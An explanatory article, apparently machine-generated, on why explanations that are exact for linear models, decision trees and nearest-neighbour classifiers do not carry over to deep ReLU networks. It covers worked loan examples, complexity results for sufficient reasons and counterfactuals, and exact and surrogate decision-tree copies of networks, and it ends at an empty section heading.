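# Why explanations of simple models do not carry over to deep networks: feature attribution and training-data attribution

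## How three simple models explain their own predictions

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer program fits to past cases. In supervised learning, the program is given the right answer for each of these cases, and the resulting model can then produce answers for new ones. The details that describe a case are the model's features, such as a loan applicant's income and debt, the pixels of a scan, or the words of a message. An explanation of a prediction is an account of why the model gave that output for that case. An applicant who is denied a loan may want an explanation in order to contest the decision or do better next time. US law requires lenders to provide one, and the Federal Reserve's official commentary on Regulation B, the equal credit opportunity rule, requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

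Some models' predictions are easy to explain because the explanation can restate the calculation. Deep neural networks, the models behind current image and language systems, can't be explained so easily, so researchers have built substitutes. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to one output. Training-data attribution gives each training example a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the model's behaviour. A third approach replaces the network with a decision tree that approximates it. All three borrow from simpler models in which the corresponding explanation is exact, so we first look at why it is exact there.

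### One loan, three models

Suppose a bank decides on loans using two features, yearly income and existing debt, both measured in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 1.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results along with a constant. Let the bank's model be

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1

and let the bank lend whenever the score is above zero. The applicant scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 and gets the loan.

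To see how much income and debt contributed, we have to compare the 8 and the −3 with the same terms for other applicants. Nearly everyone has some income, so a positive income term means little on its own. Molnar makes the same point in *Explain Individual Predictions*, using a forecast of bicycle rentals on a January day: a weight times a feature value makes sense only when compared with that product across the rest of the data. The average applicant at this bank has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, and scores 6 − 6 + 1 = 1. Our applicant scores 5 points more. Income accounts for 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 of those points and debt for the other −3 × (1 − 2) = 3.

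Lenders can already choose their reasons this way. One method the Regulation B commentary accepts is to pick the factors on which an applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who barely passed. At our bank, someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 3 would score −4. They would be 2 points below the average applicant on income and 3 below on debt, so the refusal letter would list debt first. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason.

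The account is true only if effects are additive and the same everywhere. An extra unit of income adds 2 points whatever the applicant's income or debt. We can therefore also use the weights to calculate what the model would have output for inputs that never occurred. A counterfactual is a statement of what the model would have output if an input, or the training data, had been different. With a debt of 3, our applicant would have scored 8 − 9 + 1 = 0 and the bank would have refused, as it would have with any larger debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes giving applicants such statements, for example that an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and one of £45,000 would have led to an offer.

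A decision tree predicts with a sequence of tests instead of a sum. Each test checks one feature, and its result determines either the next test or the leaf that holds the prediction. Suppose the bank uses a tree to refuse anyone whose debt is 3 or more and lend to anyone else whose income is at least 2. The explanation for our applicant is the path through the tree: debt is below 3 and income is at least 2, so the bank lends. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) say trees are considered interpretable partly because a path represents an explanation and may be short.

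For a decision tree to explain its own prediction, the path to that prediction has to be short, and its tests have to concern features whose names mean something to the reader. According to the *Decision Tree* page in the documentation for InterpretML, a software package for interpretable models, trees of low depth are easy to interpret but soon become unintelligible as depth grows. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped create the classic tree-building algorithm CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the B applies to CART rather than to trees in general, since newer algorithms find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

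A nearest-neighbour classifier has neither weights nor tests. It stores past cases, finds the k that lie closest to the new one, and returns the majority answer. Take k = 3, measure distance in a straight line on a chart of income against debt, and let these be the four past borrowers nearest to our applicant:

| Past borrower | Income | Debt | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | repaid |
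| B | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | repaid |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.41 | defaulted |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2.24 | defaulted |

The three nearest records, A, B and C, vote two to one for the loan, and they are the explanation of the decision. Deleting every other record in the bank's files would not change it. If A's record had been missing, though, D would have replaced it and the vote would have been two to one against the loan, which is a counterfactual about the training data. We can explain the prediction this way because it is only a vote of stored examples, chosen by a distance that anyone can look up.

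### Following the calculation, or explaining it afterwards

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that models like these "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the models compute. Lipton draws the usual distinction between transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, and post-hoc explanations, which are made after the fact and convey something useful about a prediction without retracing the calculation. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can simulate it, meaning they can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. In looser senses, a model is transparent if each part has an intuitive meaning, or if its training procedure is well understood. For example, one can prove that training a linear model arrives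 at a unique solution. A post-hoc explanation can be a sentence in plain English, a heat map over an image, or a list of similar cases.

Post-hoc explanation is legitimate. Lipton points out that it is the only kind people give for their own decisions, since how someone decides may be quite distinct from how they explain the decision. It also lets an engineer keep an accurate model and explain it later. But it is hard to check because, unlike a restatement of a linear model's arithmetic, it is a separate account that can misdescribe the model.

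Rudin argues that a simpler model built to explain another must differ from the original somewhere, because if it matched on every input, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees on 90 per cent of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10 per cent, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the outputs agree, the two models may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did as well. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can reproduce the scores using a feature that the original does not use. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.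 The company keeps the model secret, so outsiders cannot inspect it to find out.

Linear models and trees are not automatically transparent. Lipton argues that a linear model with a vast number of features, or a very deep tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. According to Rudin's more recent paper, whether a small model can match a large one depends on the kind of problem. When the outcome is partly a matter of chance and the data fit in a table, as with loans or medical risk, small trees and additive models usually do about as well as anything else. Rudin's team found, for example, that no complex method improved on logistic regression for predicting manhole fires in New York. With images and language, there is little noise to limit accuracy (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair), and enormous neural networks perform best. The models that most need explaining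 are therefore the hardest to replace with small, interpretable ones.

### What a deep network computes

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. In symbols, a layer turns its input x into

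max(0, Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b a list of biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU and simply outputs its sum. Layers between input and output are called hidden, and a network with several of them is deep. The ReLU matters more than its simplicity suggests. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so without it any stack of layers would collapse into one linear model.

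The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A layer that takes in m numbers and has n units has m × n weights and n biases. With the bank's two features as input, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and a single output has 300 + 10,100 + 101 = 10,501 parameters, while the linear model has three. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the number of parameters grows with both the number of layers and their width.

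A far smaller network is enough to break the additive condition. Give it one hidden unit:

hidden = max(0, income − debt − 2)

score = 5 × hidden + 1

For our applicant, the hidden value is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 and the score is 6. For the average applicant, the sum is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0, so the score is 1. These are the same scores the linear model gave, 5 points apart. Suppose we change the average applicant into ours one feature at a time. Raising income from 3 to 4 brings the sum to 0 and leaves the score at 1. Lowering debt from 2 to 1 then raises the score to 6, so debt accounts for all 5 points. If we lower debt first, income accounts for all 5. In the linear model, the two features contributed 2 and 3 points in either order. Here the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide the 5 points between the features, so a feature-attribution formula needs an additional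 rule.

The gradient also shows the same failure. It is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input or parameter changes. The linear model's gradient with respect to income and debt is (2, −3) for every applicant. The little network's gradient is (5, −5) for our applicant and (0, 0) for the average one, where a small change in either feature does not change the output.

People who receive an explanation rarely know what kind of model it explains. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who is refused a loan and told that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. This plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also work, and that being two years older will not change the result.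 In a linear model, a positive weight on the balance guarantees the first assumption, and the weight on age shows whether the second holds. The paper contrasts this with the decision boundary of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. There, the counterfactual is correct for the exact point it describes, but going further in the recommended direction turns the approval back into a refusal.

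A ReLU also resembles a test in a tree, since its sum is either above zero or not. But the hidden unit described earlier tests whether income exceeds debt by more than 2, which already mixes two features. Tests in a second layer use weighted mixtures of the first layer's outputs, which have no names. The network with 10,501 parameters applies 200 such tests to every applicant, while the tree applied two. Rudin cites psychological research that a person can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and counts deep networks as black boxes because they are too complicated for anyone to comprehend. Complexity is a separate obstacle from the lack of additivity, since even the one-unit network, which anybody can simulate with pencil and paper, has no fixed contribution for income.

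What remains is the vote of stored examples, and training is what does away with it. Training needs a measure of error, the loss: a number that is large when the model is wrong about an example and small when it is right. Suppose the bank's records contain a past borrower with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, whose repayment earned a rating of 8. The one-unit network outputs 6. With the squared difference as the loss, the loss is 4. The next step is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter, working back from the output layer to the input, and to move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes the rule as the old value minus the gradient times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step does this:

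| Parameter | Before | Gradient of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on income | 1 | −80 | 1.08 |
| Weight on debt | −1 | −20 | −0.98 |
| Bias of the hidden unit | −2 | −20 | −1.98 |
| Weight on the hidden unit | 5 | −4 | 5.004 |
| Bias of the score | 1 | −4 | 1.004 |

The network now outputs 7.81 for this borrower, and the loss has dropped from 4 to about 0.04. The step also raised the score of a different person, with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, from 6 to 8.31, although it used no record of that person. This happened because the example changed all five parameters, which the network uses to score everyone.

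Real training repeats such steps many times, usually with the average loss over a small batch of examples. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) recommends this because it takes much less computation than going through the whole collection for each step. How far an example moves the parameters depends on where earlier examples have left them. The network also has no ready-made distance for identifying the examples that mattered to a prediction. An engineer can list the training cases whose hidden values most resemble those of a new applicant, a method Lipton describes, and the list may be informative, but the network does not compute its score from it. After training, the bank could delete all its records and the network would still give the same scores, whereas the nearest-neighbour classifier could not make a prediction without them.

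## Which questions a simple model can and cannot answer

Anyone can trace a small linear model, a short tree or a nearest-neighbour vote by hand, but the trace may not show what the person asking wants to know. The bank's tree, for example, requires a debt below 3 and then an income of at least 2. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 4 fails the debt test, and the path ends there. The path accurately shows how the tree reached its decision, but it doesn't show that the applicant's income is also too low, so if they pay off the debt and apply again, they will fail the income test.

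Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends on the question. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this idea exact for models whose features and outputs are all yes or no. Among the questions they define are these:

- The smallest change is the smallest number of features whose values have to change for the prediction to flip. For the refused applicant it is two, since both debt and income have to change.
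- A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever the other features are. The full set always qualifies, so the informative one is the smallest. The refused applicant has two sufficient reasons of size one: a debt of 4 leads to refusal at any income, and an income of 1 leads to refusal at any debt. The path mentions only the debt.

### What each question costs

Barceló and colleagues compared models by how quickly the work of answering questions about a model grows with its size. They count a question as easy if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p")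 is a level higher and includes problems where even checking a proposed solution can take an NP-hard search. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the prediction? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
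| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

A "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem can be verified quickly from a single counterexample, but finding that counterexample can take as long as solving an NP-complete problem. The hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems, are probably even harder than the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ.

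The linear model answers the first three questions well because it adds up the separate effects of its features. The proof uses the weights 3, −5 and −2, which a bank might use to score loan applicants. The bank starts everyone at 5 points, adds 3 for owning a home, and subtracts 5 for a missed payment and 2 for a second loan. It lends if the total is zero or more. An applicant who owns a home, has never missed a payment and has a second loan scores 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. The clean payment record helps this applicant most, at 5 points, followed by the home at 3 and the second loan at −2.

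Finding the smallest change that reverses the decision and finding the smallest sufficient reason for it each take one sort and a few sums. The first is done by flipping features in order from the top of the ranking. Without the clean record the score is 1 and the bank still lends. Without the home as well it is −2 and the bank refuses, so the smallest change is two features. No other pair could lower the score further, so no others need checking. The second is done by holding the top k features fixed and setting all the others to their worst values. With only the clean record fixed, the worst case is an applicant with no home and a second loan, who scores 3 and is still approved, so the clean record is a sufficient reason by itself.

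Such a ranking needs each feature to be worth a fixed number of points, but in the one-unit network described earlier, income was worth 0 or 5 points depending on the debt. Features can interact in far more complicated ways in larger networks, because a ReLU can act as a logic gate. If x and y are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x" and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y", so a network of modest size can encode any logical formula. For example, a network's features could be towns, and its output could be yes when the selected towns include at least one end of every road on a map. If no town is selected, the smallest change that turns the output to yes is to select the smallest set of towns that covers all the roads. Finding that set is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method can turn every network into an equivalent tree,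 because the smallest change could then be found quickly from the tree.

In a decision tree, the smallest change that reverses an answer is the fewest features one has to flip to reach a leaf with the opposite answer. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values, held fixed, block every path to such a leaf. Choosing the fewest features that do this is a covering problem, which is why finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as self-explanatory.

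Neither decision trees nor linear models are easier to analyze for every question. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of all possible home-owning applicants it would accept. It can compute this from a tree by adding up the counts at each leaf, but for a linear model the exact count is #P-complete. (An efficient algorithm can approximate it for linear models, though not for networks.) Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right way to define interpretability, which most researchers tie to human understanding. A computer can calculate this share in polynomial time even from a tree too deep for a person to read.

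### Asking for less

One way around the hardness is to accept a sufficient reason that is irreducible, meaning that it stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple method for trees, which starts with all the features and keeps dropping one as long as the rest still fix the prediction. The result can be larger than necessary. Suppose a model outputs yes exactly when feature 3 and at least one of features 1 and 2 are on. If all three are off, the model outputs no, and feature 3 alone is enough to fix that prediction. But a search that drops feature 3 first ends with features 1 and 2, because it cannot drop either without losing sufficiency.

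Another complaint about sufficient reasons is that they are too strict. They must hold for every possible setting of the remaining features, however strange, so they can grow to include almost every feature. A looser definition requires only that the prediction stays the same with some probability, such as 95 per cent, when the other features vary at random. Arenas and colleagues proved that this makes sufficient reasons harder to compute for trees, where finding even an irreducible set becomes NP-hard. The difficulty arises because fixing more features can lower the probability. In one of their examples with three features, the empty set and the full set both meet a threshold of 5/8, but removing any single feature from the full set breaks it, so a search that drops features one by one cannot get past the full set.

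Averaging over many inputs removes that obstacle. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) showed that when sufficiency is averaged across a dataset, fixing more features never reduces it. Dropping features one at a time therefore works again, in polynomial time, even for a neural network. But an applicant who asks why they were refused is asking about a single prediction, for which the problem remains hard.

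### A handful of linear models

A small ensemble, or group of models that vote on each prediction, can be as hard to explain as the hardest entry in the second row of the table, even if every model in it is linear. *What Makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ensemble of five linear models, the same as for a network. Finding the smallest change is NP-complete for an ensemble of two.

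Two linear models are enough to make the problem hard because together they can test whether a sum of numbers equals a target. One tests whether the sum reaches the target, and the other tests whether it stays at or below it. The hardness proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a given target. Features are still easy to rank for each model alone, but the rankings differ, and no single ranking works for both.

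Ensembles of trees are computationally easier to explain than ensembles of linear models. For any fixed number of trees, Bassan and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change takes polynomial time, and that finding the smallest sufficient reason is still much easier than for five linear models. But a large enough vote of tiny trees is as hard to explain as a vote of big ones, so, on computational grounds alone, they advise practitioners who care about explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones.

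### Neighbours without features

We can identify the stored examples behind a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction, but knowing which three past borrowers were used does not tell us whether income or debt decided the vote. A chart would show this if there were only two features, but with hundreds, the neighbours may be too complicated to compare by eye. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the two feature questions about this model too, in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*.

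Their example is a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 9s using the single nearest training image. Each image has 784 black or white pixels. The classifier correctly labels one test image as a 4, and the usual explanation is to show the nearest stored 4. A more specific explanation is the smallest change that would alter the label, which here is flipping 13 particular pixels so that the nearest stored image is a 9. Those pixels lie where the shapes of the two digits differ. Neither explanation replaces the other, since the 13 pixels don't identify the training image that the classifier used.

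How hard it is to find such pixels depends on how the classifier measures distance. The table gives the results for k neighbours, where k is a fixed odd number.

| Distance | Smallest change | Checking a sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Sum of the differences in each feature | NP-complete | polynomial time for k = 1, coNP-complete for k ≥ 3 | NP-complete for k = 1, at least NP-hard for k ≥ 3 |
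| Number of yes/no features that differ | NP-complete | polynomial time for k = 1, coNP-complete for k ≥ 3 | NP-complete for k = 1, Σ₂ᵖ-complete for k ≥ 3 |

Under straight-line distance, the points equally far from two stored examples form a flat surface. The inputs that get a particular answer therefore fill a collection of flat-sided regions, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in each. Under the other distances, the boundaries are not flat. Even with straight-line distance, the number of regions grows quickly with k, so the method is practical only for small k. The bottom right entry is surprising because, with three neighbours and yes/no features, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard for a model with no training and no hidden units as it is for a deep network.

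### Worst cases and real cases

These results are all about the worst case. If the standard assumptions hold, no algorithm is fast on every model and input of a given type, but an engineer with one model and one input may never meet a bad case. For example, finding the 13 pixels is an instance of an NP-complete problem, and the researchers still found them.

Barceló and colleagues used solvers, general-purpose programs that search huge numbers of combinations and rule out most of them without checking each one. On a 2020 laptop, they computed explanations for nearest-neighbour classifiers with hundreds of features and thousands of stored points in under two minutes. They tested only k = 1 and call the experiments preliminary. Arenas and colleagues also used solvers to find small sufficient reasons for decision trees, including trees trained on handwritten digits. So although these problems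 are NP-hard, it has still been worth using solvers on these models.

We shouldn't expect the same of large networks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that a network's smallest sufficient reason is hard even to approximate. Even if the other features take one fixed set of reference values instead of varying freely, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer much better than a list of all the features, again under standard assumptions. The paper notes that such theorems do not limit how fast a heuristic (a method without guarantees) can run, but that existing heuristics often scale badly, and that some shrink the input first or consider only predictions the network makes with a wide margin.

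It proposes training a network to output a sufficient reason along with each prediction. The training loss penalizes wrong predictions, predictions that change when features outside the chosen set are altered, and larger sets. On image and language tasks, the networks produced small sets much faster than methods applied after training, with similar accuracy. The training encourages sufficiency but does not guarantee it, and it does not help explain an existing network.

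### A large weight on pure noise

A linear model can mislead for a reason unrelated to computing time. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, examined what the weights of a model reveal about the brain activity it was trained on. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version of the problem. There are two measurements:

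x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose we want to recover a signal from two measurements, where x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 5, the measurements are 8 and 5. The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which returns exactly 3 whatever the noise. By itself, x₂ carries no information about the signal, and the rule uses it only to remove the noise from x₁. But the weights are 1 and −1, so someone who reads weights as importance would conclude that the two measurements matter equally.

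Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A reading of 130 might be normal at age 60 but a warning sign at 30. A good model has to adjust for age, so it gives age a weight even though the disease is equally common in old and young people.

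In this example, age does change the score, and its weight gives the exact amount per year. People often also infer from a large weight that the feature must be related to the outcome, and the example refutes that inference. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin among those who hold it. This conclusion goes too far if the question is what the model computes.

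For that purpose, Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, the output is the signal, and x₂ is noise that varies independently of it, so x₂ scores zero. Researchers still use this correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions. But the corrected score misses the model's dependence on x₂, since adding 1 to x₂ still lowers the output by 1.

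## Turning a neural network into a decision tree

A person can follow the path behind a decision tree's prediction, and a computer can solve some problems, such as finding the smallest input change that would alter the prediction, much faster for a tree than for a network. A tree that matched a given network would therefore be useful. Every ReLU network has a tree with exactly the same outputs, but that tree is usually far too large and complicated to read. The alternative is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network. A surrogate tree can be short, but its predictions sometimes differ from the network's.

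### An exact copy

The bank's one-unit network computes 5 × max(0, income − debt − 2) + 1. If income exceeds debt by more than 2, the unit is on and the score is 5 × income − 5 × debt − 9. Otherwise the unit is off and the score is 1. The network is a decision tree with one test and two leaves, except that each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed answer.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends this to larger networks. The tree tests whether each unit in the first layer is on, one unit at a time. Once it has determined this, each sum in the next layer is also a weighted sum of the original features, because the units that are on pass on their weighted sums unchanged and the others pass on zero. The tree tests these sums next. After the last hidden layer, a single linear formula remains, and it goes into the leaf.

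Suppose a network has two units in its first layer, a = max(0, income − debt − 2) and b = max(0, debt − 1), and one in its second, max(0, a − b − 1). The second-layer test depends on how the first two came out:

| Unit a | Unit b | The second-layer unit is on if |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | income − 2 × debt > 2 |
| on | off | income − debt > 3 |
| off | on or off | never |

Three units could produce 2³ = 8 leaves, but no applicant can reach two of them, so six remain. Aytekin did the same for a network with four hidden units trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5, and removing the impossible branches reduced its tree from 16 leaves to five. The tree's boundaries are not symmetric around zero, although x² is, which shows that the network has not learned the symmetry. The tree also shows that the network computes 3.47x − 2.83 for all x above 1, so at x = 10 it gives about 32 instead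 of 100.

Aytekin states the result for networks with any nonlinear function in their units. But a smooth curve is treated as infinitely many short straight pieces, so the tree becomes infinitely wide, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for ReLU networks without loops and says the difficulty is finding and storing all the pieces.

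Even if the exact tree for a large network could be stored, it would explain little about the network. The bank's original tree tested whether debt was 3 or more, which an applicant can understand and dispute. The exact tree tests whether income minus twice the debt exceeds 2, and with 50 features, each test could involve a weighted sum of all 50. Following a path through the tree would mean doing the network's arithmetic in a different order.

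### How many leaves the copy needs

An exact tree needs at least one leaf for every piece of the input space that has its own linear formula. With two features, each first-layer unit draws a straight line across the chart of income against debt. The tenth line can cross each of the nine earlier lines once, so it passes through at most ten pieces and cuts each in two. Ten units therefore give up to 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 pieces, and 100 units up to 5,051. For one hidden layer of n units and d features, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum as

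C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Aytekin warns that 64 units in the first layer mean at least 2⁶⁴ branches before any pruning. With two features, the formula shows that inputs can reach at most 2,081 of them. With 64 features or more, which even a tiny image has, the sum equals 2⁶⁴ and the formula rules out nothing.

Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to folding a sheet of paper. The layer sends several parts of the input space to the same hidden values, so any cut a later layer makes appears in all of those parts. The maximum number of pieces can then grow exponentially with depth, though it never exceeds 2 to the power of the number of units.

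Trained networks have far fewer pieces than that maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that, under reasonable conditions on the weights, the average number of pieces in a region of fixed size grows no faster than the number of units raised to the power of the number of features. In their networks trained on handwritten digits, the number of pieces on a two-dimensional plane through the input space was about half the square of the number of units, whatever the depth, and changed little during training. By that estimate, the bank's network with two hidden layers of 100 units has about 20,000 pieces, which is a tiny fraction of 2²⁰⁰ but still too many for anyone to read the tree.

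Even counting the pieces is computationally hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that finding the exact count is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and that with two or more layers it is NP-hard to tell whether a network has more than one piece. The paper also identifies six incompatible definitions of a piece in the literature. One of its examples, a network with six hidden units, has three, four, five or seven pieces depending on the definition, so counts from different papers may not be comparable.

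A network can be much smaller than its equivalent tree because all the tree's branches share the network's weights. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) start from the tree instead and use this sharing to represent 2ᴹ leaves with M units.

Software can still use an exact tree that people cannot read. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts small networks that steer simulated machines into trees, so that a program can prove facts about how the controllers behave. These proofs ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for a car that has to climb a hill, and twice as fast for a cart balancing a pole.

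### A smaller tree that imitates the network

To get a readable tree, one has to accept some disagreement. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a procedure called Trepan that treats the network as an oracle and fits a tree to its answers:

1. The network labels its own training examples, and its labels replace the true ones.
2. Trepan expands the leaf where the tree has most to gain, which it scores as the share of inputs that reach the leaf times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf with 10 per cent of the inputs and 50 per cent disagreement (0.05) comes before one with 40 per cent of the inputs and 10 per cent disagreement (0.04).
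3. To choose a test for that leaf, Trepan makes up new inputs that would reach it and asks the network to label them, until it has at least 1,000 cases. An ordinary tree-building algorithm has ever fewer examples to work with as it goes deeper.
4. It stops when a leaf almost certainly contains one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, 15 tests in the experiments.

A single node can test several conditions together, for example "at least two of these three conditions hold". On four tasks, with networks of a single hidden layer, trees of about 9 to 12 tests agreed with the network on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test examples. The trees were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data, but less accurate than the networks. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5 per cent of cases correctly, the Trepan tree 81.8 per cent and a standard tree 71.0 per cent.

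Trepan draws each feature separately, so it can query the network about combinations of feature values that never occur. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data. For each leaf, they draw new inputs from the part of that mixture that satisfies the single-feature tests leading to the leaf. They proved that with enough samples the procedure approaches the tree that unlimited sampling would produce. The resulting tree is therefore stable, but it may still disagree with the network because its size is limited.

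More leaves do not always buy more agreement. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, compared exact trees with surrogates built by C5, a standard algorithm that tests one feature at a time. These are averages over many trained networks:

| Task | Surrogate: leaves | Surrogate: tests per leaf | Surrogate: agreement | Exact tree: leaves | Exact tree: tests per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
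| Room occupancy | 2.5 | 1.2 | 99.95% | 13.5 | 11 |
| Balance scale | 19 | 2.9 | 84.6% | 20 | 10 |
| Satellite images | 71 | 5.0 | 96.8% | 81 | 9 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 86 | 6.7 | 84.9% | 110 | 11 |
| Driving a simulated flock of sheep | 1,098 | 5.3 | 92.7% | 282 | 9 |

For room occupancy, a tree small enough to memorise copies the network almost perfectly. For the flock, the surrogate tree has nearly four times as many leaves as the exact tree and still disagrees with the network in one case out of 14. The flock networks have only ten hidden units, but their decision boundaries are slanted, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary in steps.

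*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a tree whose nodes each use all the pixels instead of testing a single feature. Each node turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability of going right, so the tree can be trained by gradients, like a network. To explain a prediction, one looks at images of the weights along the most probable path. On handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels reached 94.45 per cent accuracy, and one trained partly on a network's predictions reached 96.76, against 99.21 for the network. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the second tree agreed with the network, but their error rates put agreement between 96.0 and 97.5 per cent. On letter recognition, the tree scored 81.0 per cent and the networks it learned from scored 95.9, so they must have disagreed on at least 14.9 per cent of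 cases.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports the same trade-off for surrogates fitted only around one input. As the network grew more complex, trees that test one feature at a time matched it less closely, while soft trees kept a close fit. Soft trees mix features in their tests, which restores the agreement with the network, but the tests no longer correspond to named features.

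All these procedures need only the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that an algorithm that also uses the network's hidden values can recover a decision tree in polynomial time, provided that the network computes the same function as the tree and that weighted sums of its hidden values reveal which of the tree's paths an input follows. This guarantee does not cover networks whose hidden values are organised differently.

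### Training a network that a tree can imitate

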